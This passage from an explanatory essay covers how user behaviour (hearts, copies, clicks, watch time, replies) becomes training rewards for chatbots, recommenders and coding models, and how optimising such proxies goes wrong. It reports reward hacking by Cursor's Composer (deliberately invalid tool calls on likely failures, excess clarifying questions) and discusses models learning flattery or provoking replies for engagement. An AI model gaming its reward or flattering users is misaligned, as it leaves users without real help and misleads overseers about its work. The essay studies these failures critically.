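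A defender of revealed preference could say that people like to hand decisions over, and the researchers accept that their data may reflect a lasting wish to defer. The researchers also saw only one conversation at a time. They would not have counted someone who regretted a message but told a friend instead of Claude, so the study can't show how common regret is.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as a request to be told what to do. For each prompt they generated 32 answers and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large groups of them. Disempowering answers would have been picked more often as the groups grew if the model had learned to favour them, and less often if it had learned to avoid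 them, but the rate hardly changed. This is better than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means the model offered little protection against such answers. The prompts were artificial, and another Claude model judged which answers were disempowering.

### Survey answers are proxies too

If the target is satisfaction on reflection, a survey answer is also only a proxy for it, and the answer depends on the question. In the Twitter study, readers said that the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made them happier than the chronological ones did, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A company that asked about only happiness or only anger would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the ranking was good for people. Epstein's questionnaire about values gave a more negative picture than Milli's question about individual tweets, though the platform had also changed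 between the two studies. Questions about values can also differ from questions about what people want to read, since someone can care deeply about protecting nature and not want to read about it on X.

People may also answer as the person they would like to be, or tick whatever ends the survey fastest. Surveys never collect enough answers, either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, with participants from seven large platforms. It concludes that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential, but lists the quantity and quality of the data among the main barriers to using them.

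The objection is correct, but it doesn't make behaviour the better target. A survey answer at least responds to a question about satisfaction, whereas a long visit may have nothing to do with it. The two measures also tend to be wrong for different reasons. A slow page lengthens visits without improving survey answers, and a badly worded question changes survey answers without affecting how long people stay. If a change improves both measures, neither error alone can explain the result.

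Some errors affect both the signal and the satisfaction measure it is checked against. A flattering answer may keep people reading, get a thumbs-up and produce a good survey response the next day. For tasks with a checkable result, the team should therefore include some evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether the code ran or the cited book exists. A message to a partner has no such test, so the best available check may be to ask the user twice, once when the answer appears and again after they have lived with the result.

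## Building a training reward from behaviour logs

Training requires a number for every output the model learns from, but a log records only events, such as a user copying an answer or closing a tab. To turn these events into rewards, a team chooses which ones to count, matches each to the output that caused it, and decides how to score outputs with no recorded reaction. The team then corrects for what users had a chance to see, and weights and combines the results into one number per output.

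### Choosing an event and matching it to an output

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues describe this process for Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. They wanted an event that was common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and clearly positive or negative. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Users give hearts on purpose, so they are explicit feedback, although the paper calls them implicit signals.

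To compare hearts with thumbs, the researchers looked at which new users were still active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The researchers controlled for how many prompts people sent on their first day, but these are still correlations across users, so training the chatbot to earn more hearts might not keep more people.

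Each heart belongs to one answer, so it is easy to match. But a complaint in someone's fifth message may be about the second answer, and a click on one page of search results can show that an earlier page failed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, Radlinski and Joachims (2005) grouped searches for the same information into chains and used later clicks to judge earlier results. Suppose the person looking for the Greenfield accident clicked a page after rewording the query. Their method would also rank this page above the results the person had passed over for the first query. The logs don't record which results people saw, so the researchers used an eye-tracking study of 36 students to make an assumption: people look at every result down to the one below their last click, or at the top two if they click nothing.

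The method treats a click as a comparison in which the clicked page is probably better than the ones the user skipped, though all of them may be poor. In simulations, the ranking improved even when 48% of the comparisons were wrong, but it improved less as errors increased. Errors that all point in the same direction are more harmful than random errors, and misreading users' silence produces many of them.

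### Deciding what silence means

The simplest rule is a time limit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source system that suggests code while a developer types. If the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, or makes another edit, the system records a rejection. If a developer needs twelve seconds to read a long suggestion, the system records a rejection while they are still reading, so the rule probably penalises suggestions that take time to read. The published results don't test this, because the team had too few real users and relied on a language model's scores instead.

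Late feedback causes the same error. If an advertising system trains on an ad before the user clicks it, the system treats the ad as a failure. X's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* describes ways to compensate for these "fake negatives" during training.

Most answers never get a reaction, however long the company waits. Han and colleagues labelled every answer without a heart as 0. They built a training set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to give the classifier enough of them to learn from. The resulting scores are much higher than the true chance of a heart, but they can still be used to rank answers. The scores depend both on how much users like an answer and on whether people send hearts in that kind of conversation. The researchers noticed that hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and chats where users bonded with the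 AI, and that people often used one to end a conversation warmly.

The second influence can overwhelm the first. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers in factual chats and 100 in casual ones, and users like 60 of each. They copy 50% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the casual ones, and never copy an answer they dislike. The log therefore contains 30 copies from factual chats and 3 from casual ones. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad will rate the factual answers as ten times as good.

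If the company knew the copying rates, it could correct the totals:

factual: 30 ÷ 0.50 = 60

casual: 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

But the log contains only the copies. Three copies could equally come from 6 good answers of which users copied half.

### Separating liking from acting

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes a method called ImplicitRM, which tries to learn both rates together. It starts from

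copy = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user would copy the answer if they liked it, and 0 if not. Of the four resulting groups, the log identifies only the one where both values are 1, because only those users copy the answer. The table shows the four groups for the invented example, assuming that people are equally inclined to act whether or not they like an answer.

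| Group | Liked it | Inclined to act | In the log | Factual | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy | 30 | 3 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing | 30 | 57 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing | 20 | 2 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing | 20 | 38 |

ImplicitRM uses two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates a, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user was inclined to act. If nobody copied the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is, leaving out a tiny stabilising constant,

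a(1 − t) ÷ (1 − at)

With the true rates in the example, the probability that an uncopied answer is good is 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 43% for factual answers and 0.57 ÷ 0.97 = 59% for casual ones. Training then counts each uncopied casual answer as 59% good and 41% bad. Both networks update using these probabilities and produce new estimates of a and t, and the process repeats.

The paper proves that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that it equals, on average, the objective the company would calculate if it knew what every user thought. This condition is hard to meet because the company doesn't know the group probabilities. Suppose users copy 3 out of 100 answers in casual chats, and the networks start with the wrong guess that users like 6% of the answers and copy half of those. The formula gives each of the 97 uncopied answers a 3.1% chance of being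 good, which adds up to 3. With the 3 copied answers, that makes 6 out of 100, which matches the wrong guess and so doesn't correct it. Patterns across many kinds of prompt may help the networks avoid this, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

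| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the labels measure | Helpfulness | Overall quality | Severity of harm |
| Every uncopied answer counts as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three, though the best competing methods achieved most of the improvement over the naive approach. Disabling either part of the method lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 when the researchers ruled out hidden positives and to 0.65 when they stopped the method from learning how likely people were to act. The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots and tested them on HarmBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 93% after training with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competing method and 84% with the naive one.

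However, the researchers simulated all the feedback. They divided the rated answers into good and bad, then randomly chose which good answers to count as "copied". As the paper describes it, the chance that a simulated user acted on an answer depended only on whether the answer was good. The test therefore didn't reproduce the difference between factual and casual chats, one of the main problems the method is meant to solve. The simulation also conflicts with the method's derivation, which assumes that acting doesn't depend on preference once the prompt and answer are known.

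The simulated users in the safety tests also approved only of the safer answers, but real users may not. Han and colleagues found that people tended not to react positively to refusals, and their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

### Correcting for what people saw

People look at the top search results more than at lower ones, so the top results get more clicks even when they are no better. This is called position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for it by dividing each click by its propensity, which here means the probability that the user looked at that position. This technique is called inverse propensity weighting.

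In this invented example, 1,000 people make the same search.

| | Position | Chance of being seen | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 1 | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Result B | 4 | 25% | 100 | 400 |

Result A got 200 clicks from the 1,000 people who saw it, while result B got 100 clicks from the 250 who saw it, so the click rate was 20% for A and 40% for B. Weighting clicks corrects for this difference in exposure. If a share r of users want a result and a share p look at it, a share r × p click it, and dividing by p gives r.

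To train a ranking, Joachims and colleagues add up the new position of every clicked result, with each click weighted in this way, and look for the ranking with the lowest total. If only A and B compete for the top two places, the totals are

A first: 200 × 1 + 400 × 2 = 1,000

B first: 400 × 1 + 200 × 2 = 800

so B moves to the top. With raw clicks the totals would be 400 and 500, and A would stay there.

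The researchers tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. To estimate the propensities, they spent seven days swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. If an article gets 30% as many clicks in fifth place as it does in first, people presumably look at fifth place about 30% as often. The lowest estimate for any position was about 12%. They then trained on three weeks of ordinary clicks and compared rankings by mixing their results on live pages. The corrected ranking beat one trained on raw clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Simulations helped to explain this result. More data hardly improved the ranking trained on raw clicks, because it reduces random errors but leaves the bias.

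Tiny propensities make the correction unstable. If only 1% of people look at a result, each click counts 100 times, so two accidental clicks look like 200 interested users. In the simulations, the corrected ranking did worse than the uncorrected one when there was little data. Engineers can reduce the instability by setting a minimum propensity, which is called clipping. With a minimum of 5%, no click counts more than 20 times, although this slightly biases the estimate.

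The company may also not know the propensities. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities was tolerable, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and the way results are presented may make propensities learned from real logs inaccurate. It used fixed weights instead, rising from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. Joachims and colleagues gave a click on the tenth result a weight of 10 in their main simulations, so the choice of propensity model can change a click's weight about fourfold.

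If the propensity is zero, there are no clicks to reweight. A chatbot that has never written a blunt answer has no logged reactions to one. To learn how people would respond, a company has to show some outputs that its current model wouldn't choose, and some users will get a worse result.

Even with perfect propensities, the correction estimates only how people would behave if they had seen everything. If result B has a misleading headline, correct weighting shows that 40% of people would click it, but not whether they would be glad they did.

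### How reward values set a threshold

After these corrections, the team still has to decide how much each event is worth. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a developer's next edit, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their 2025 solution with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance that the developer accepts is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

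0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will stay silent below that point. More generally, if acceptance earns A and rejection costs R, a suggestion is worth showing when

p > R ÷ (A + R)

With values of 0.75 and 0.25, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Swapping the values would raise the threshold from 25% to 75%, while multiplying both by ten wouldn't change it. The team can't determine the right threshold from the log, because it depends on how much an interruption bothers a developer compared with how much a good suggestion helps.

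Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code. If the reward ignored size, adding a closing bracket would get the same score as writing a whole function.

An alternative is to train a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis that the post cites, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used 11 facts about the situation to score each suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used a policy gradient method, in which the model varies its behaviour and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. This method needs data from the version being trained, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This short turnaround is possible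 because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities was the same, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions. With a hypothetical old acceptance rate of 30%, rejections would fall from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed. Developers were probably less distracted, but the post doesn't report whether they kept the code they accepted.

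### How YouTube turned clicks into watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes an earlier example of reward weights in YouTube's ranking system. The system used logistic regression, which normally learns the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by the number of times people saw a video and didn't click. The engineers weighted each clicked example by the time the person watched and each unclicked example by 1.

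*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, works through what this does. Suppose the system shows videos N times, people click k times, and they watch for W seconds in total. The weighted odds are then

W ÷ (N − k) = (W ÷ N) × 1 ÷ (1 − k/N)

The first part, W ÷ N, is the average watch time per video shown. The second part is close to 1 if people rarely click, so the odds are approximately the expected watch time. Suppose the system shows 1,000 videos, and people click on 20 and watch each of those for 300 seconds. The true average is 6 seconds per video shown, and the method gives 6,000 ÷ 980 = 6.12.

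The approximation fails when clicks are common. In the blog post's simulation, where people clicked half the time, the estimate was 12.6 when the true average was 6.3. This matters for apps that play short videos automatically, where almost every video shown counts as a view. Some have adapted the method by treating only unusually long views as clicks. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) adds that the method works poorly with varied video lengths and with the few very long watch times. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) instead predicts viewing time directly, and reports that this increased viewing time and revenue in an A/B test.

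These methods predict watch time better, but they keep the original assumption about its value. In YouTube's method, a ten-minute view counts as much as ten one-minute views. This discourages clickbait, because a video people abandon after five seconds counts for very little, but it also favours long videos.

### Combining several signals

Most platforms combine several behaviours into one score. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a formula from leaked TikTok documents:

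score = P(like) × w₁ + P(comment) × w₂ + expected play time × w₃ + P(play) × w₄

P is the predicted probability of each action, and the w's are weights that people at the company choose, generally using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

These weights work like the reward values in Cursor's example. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter article, Twitter's 2023 code gave a weight of about −369 to a user reporting a post and +75 to a reply that the post's author engaged with. A 0.2% chance of a report would almost cancel a 1% chance of such a reply. X released the code for a newer system in May 2026.

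A badly chosen weight can promote harmful or low-quality content. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. But someone who reacts angrily to a post may not want to see more like it. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

Milli, Pierson and Garg offer a rule for choosing weights. They measure how faithful a behaviour is to what users value by how much more likely people are to do it for a better item than for a worse one. They define value as the user's judgement on reflection. Rare behaviours are also harder to predict accurately, which adds noise to the ranking. If the errors in predicting different behaviours are independent, the best weight for users is proportional to

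faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

As an invented example, suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, while clicks have 0.1 and 0.01. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives likes a weight of 3.3 and clicks a weight of 10. Clicks get three times the weight despite being a third as faithful, because the system predicts them much more accurately. This helps explain why companies use weak signals even when they have better ones, although the relative weight on clicks should fall as the system gets better at predicting likes.

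The researchers applied the rule to a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights gave users more estimated value than weights that ignored variance. They also reduced misinformation and favoured better-quality websites, although the rule wasn't designed to do either.

Publishers also change what they produce to suit the weights. Leaked Facebook documents reported that European political parties felt a ranking change had forced them to be more negative. In the researchers' model, how easily publishers can manipulate a behaviour doesn't affect the user, because two competing publishers make equal efforts, which cancel out. A chatbot's answers all come from one model, so there is no competitor to offset any manipulation.

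At Meta, Han and colleagues combined their prediction of hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on comparisons by expert annotators. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training used the one with the highest reward. Each reward had its own prompts, so the safety reward didn't directly check answers to the prompts used for hearts. The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for hearts. They then compared the resulting models in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per model.

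| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | Lower by a similar amount |

The rate of hearts comes from real users, while the helpfulness and safety scores come from the reward models. The paper's introduction says that the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results show that both scores fell. The researchers considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They could measure how much each weight lowered helpfulness and safety, but their experiment couldn't determine how much of either was worth giving up for more hearts.

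## What happens when a model is optimised for the signal

Every signal in the previous sections measures satisfaction with some error. When a company only monitors the signal, it can average over many users, and random errors largely cancel out. The errors stop cancelling once the company picks answers or trains a model for high scores, because an answer can score highly by being good or by having a large error in its favour. This is why Goodhart's law applies even to a signal that was accurate when the company checked it.

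### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and the company shows the user the one with the highest signal, where

signal = satisfaction + error

Suppose the signal is the sum of satisfaction and error, which are independent and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 draws from such a distribution averages 2.51, so a company that could choose by satisfaction itself would get an average satisfaction of 2.51. The signal has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the highest of 100 signals averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. On average, half of this is satisfaction and half is error, so choosing by the signal gives the user a satisfaction of 1.77.

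Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. With averages of 0, it is

expected satisfaction = signal × variance of satisfaction ÷ (variance of satisfaction + variance of error)

If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the best of 100 answers scores 5.61, of which only 1.12 is satisfaction. If the standard deviation is 3, the best answer scores 7.93, of which only 0.79 is satisfaction. The winning score rises as the signal gets worse, so a high score is not evidence that the signal is good.

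Choosing from more answers still raises satisfaction in this example, from 1.77 for the best of 100 to 2.72 for the best of 10,000. Satisfaction is lower than the score indicates, but it never falls as the number of answers grows.

That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Dwell time probably has such errors, since most visits last seconds or minutes but a forgotten tab can stay open all night. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a huge extra error, and these errors vary so much in size that the answer with the largest one always wins. An answer that wins this way has an average satisfaction of 0, the same as an answer picked at random. The table shows the average satisfaction from the chosen answer.

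| Answers to choose from | Chosen by satisfaction | Chosen by signal, normal errors | Chosen by signal, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A team that tested this signal by using it to choose among 10 or 100 answers would see hardly anything wrong, but with 10,000 answers the signal would do no better than picking one at random.

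Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They consider only outputs whose signal exceeds some threshold, then raise the threshold. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of satisfaction, average satisfaction returns to its level without selection. If the error's tail is very light and satisfaction has no upper limit, average satisfaction keeps rising. Both proofs assume that error and satisfaction are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably untrue in practice.

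### Why staying close to the original model may not help

Developers usually try to limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from the version they started with. They measure the distance with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained model gives high probability to outputs that the original would rarely produce.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1 in t². A model can raise its average score by 10 if it produces outputs with an error of 1,000 on 1% of occasions and otherwise behaves as before. The original model produces such outputs about once in a million times, so the KL divergence is roughly

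0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.000001) = 0.09

which is very little. With errors of a million, the model needs them only once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.0002. With normal errors, an error of 1,000 is so rare that the same strategy would have a divergence of around 5,000, and the penalty would rule it out. In the heavy-tailed case, a developer could see a large gain in reward and a tiny KL divergence while users were no better off.

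Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked approximately normal, as did one model's scores for random strings of text. The other model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the ones they found raised the reward very little for the KL divergence they required. These results are reassuring about reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers, but they are little evidence about raw behaviour, such as hours spent on a page. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents the problem, and WeChat's weights for clicks have such a limit.

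### Measuring how far a proxy can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

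The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed

score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly it begins to hurt. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and 1.00 for the best of 100, but only 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The researchers had settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

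Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only slow the rise, so the errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the answers. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the best attainable score at a given distance from the original model, and acted much like stopping the training early.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the real gain is roughly proportional to

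√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model brings no extra gain and risks a loss. Increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M by half, so the attainable gain rises by only about 22%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimisation behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback, which supports the simple arithmetic above.

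In both studies, though, every label came from the quantity the researchers wanted to improve. Dwell time is not the same as satisfaction, so training a reward model on more dwell-time data makes it better at predicting dwell time but does not remove any consistent gap between the two.

### When the model can produce the error itself

The errors described so far happen by chance. The problem is worse when a model can cause the errors itself, because training then makes it do so more often.

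In an invented example, a chatbot's answers have room for ten sentences. Each useful sentence adds 1 to both satisfaction and the signal. Each flattering sentence adds 2 to the signal but subtracts 0.5 from satisfaction. The original model never flatters, so the signal equals satisfaction in its logs, and checking them would show a perfect correlation. Training for the signal would then push the model towards ten flattering sentences, which give a signal of 20 and a satisfaction of −5, whereas ten useful sentences would score 10 on both.

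The old logs can't reveal this problem, however large they are, because they contain no flattery.

### How Cursor's Composer learned to avoid bad scores

The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that completes larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers normally train such models in simulated coding environments. Because simulated users are much less realistic than simulated computers can be, Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users.

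Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to catch serious regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users who let Cursor choose their model. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. As with Tab, this speed keeps the training data current. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

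They report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and edits that survive are better evidence than edits a developer merely accepts. But the post gives no starting rates or sample sizes, and the shorter wait may explain some of the fall in complaints.

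During training, Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by sending an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. These numbers are invented. The expected reward for trying is

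0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

while a discarded attempt earns 0. With these rewards, a broken call beats an honest attempt on every task with less than a 50% chance of success. Training makes failed attempts less likely but leaves broken calls alone, so the share of broken calls grows.

The hack also inflates the average reward. Suppose Composer gets 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and faces 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 30% chance. If it tries them all, it completes 60 and its average reward is 0.2. If it sends broken calls on all the hard ones, it completes only 45, but Cursor discards the broken attempts, so the average over the rest rises to 0.8.

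Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. When a broken call earns a reward of −1, even the task with a 30% chance of success is worth trying. A reward of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, where making no suggestion can be useful, but a broken command doesn't help someone who has asked for a bug fix.

The second hack was harder to recognise as a hack. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer never reached a point where another question would lower its reward overall, and the share of responses with edits was falling steeply. Cursor noticed this by monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

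This behaviour could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B tests, the share of edits that survive. In an invented example, Composer gets 100 requests and edits the code every time. 90% of its edits survive on the 80 easy requests and 40% on the 20 risky ones, for an overall survival rate of 80%. If Composer instead responds to the risky requests with questions, 72 of its 80 edits survive. The rate rises to 90%, but users get fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of edits alongside the survival rate, so readers can't tell whether this contributed to the 2.28%.

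### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, because it could exploit every step from data collection to the reward calculation. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing else to check it against. Real users have work to finish and will notice when it isn't done, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw that developers can fix.

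This is partly right, since someone who asks for a bug fix and gets a third clarifying question is likely to complain. But users' complaints can correct the model only if they affect the reward. In the first hack, users could presumably see that Composer had failed, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown it. According to the post, the company caught the second hack through its own monitoring, not through users' reactions.

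The argument is weaker still when users can't see the fault. Code with a security hole may run perfectly, and the user may keep it and thank the model. Jackson and colleagues say users currently respond within about an hour of an edit. That is long enough to find out that a program crashes, but may be too short to find out that it loses data once a month. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that are visible in the result.

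They also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. This is true by definition, and the two hacks show how hard that condition is to meet.

### What early chatbots learned from replies

Two experiments from 2023 tested what happens when a chatbot optimises for conversation. Their models were far weaker than current ones, but the experiments used data from real users.

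In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and as many of its replies. They labelled each of the chatbot's messages as good or bad according to what the person did next. One version counted any reply as good, another required at least 20 words, and others required at least five words and a positive or joyful tone. They trained a classifier to predict each label. The chatbot wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

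Crowd workers compared the chosen messages with those of the original chatbot. The second column in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost. A language model labelled whether messages were controversial, unfriendly or off-topic, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What counted as good | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
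|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 11% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% |

Rewarding any reply made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest it may have provoked people into answering once more. Rewarding joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages. But judges gave the largest lead to the version that aimed for long replies, even though it was less friendly than the original. An overall preference score would not have shown that side effect.

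The percentages come in steps of half a point, so the researchers may have judged about 200 messages from each version. If so, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of about seven messages and could be due to chance. The fall in controversial messages is less likely to be due to chance.

The positive labels had drawbacks too. The version trained on joyful replies was slightly more insincere than the original, at 22.5% compared with 20%, and Pang and colleagues point out that less controversy may mean fewer serious discussions of injustice or everyday misfortune. The chatbot only chose among 20 messages it might have written anyway, so the experiment applied little pressure and can't show what a model would do after long training to please people.

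Chai, a company that runs an app for chatting with characters, treated engagement as the goal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue that people talk for longer and come back more often if they find a social chatbot captivating. They tried several labels for a good response, including whether the user replied to it, did not ask for another, or gave it a high star rating. A reward model trained on such labels then chose among several candidate responses, four in the first experiments.

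In A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. With the simplest labels, the gain in conversation length grew steadily to about 50% as the training data increased from 62,000 examples to 24 million, although some of this growth came from giving the reward model more of each conversation as input.

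Irvine and colleagues treat longer conversations and returning users as direct evidence that the chatbot is engaging, as would a defender of revealed preference. Retention is stronger evidence than a few extra messages. But optimising BlenderBot for the same signal, whether the user replied, made it more controversial without making it better liked. Both results could be right, because the two experiments measured different outcomes. A chatbot can draw people into longer conversations with messages that an outside reader wouldn't prefer.

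A history of training for engagement does not show that an app will use every manipulative tactic. Chai has such a history, but in the later study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes, it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companions. Its models may have changed by then, and nobody tested the effect of the training separately.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on users' ratings to see whether it would learn to manipulate the users. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, because running the experiment on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

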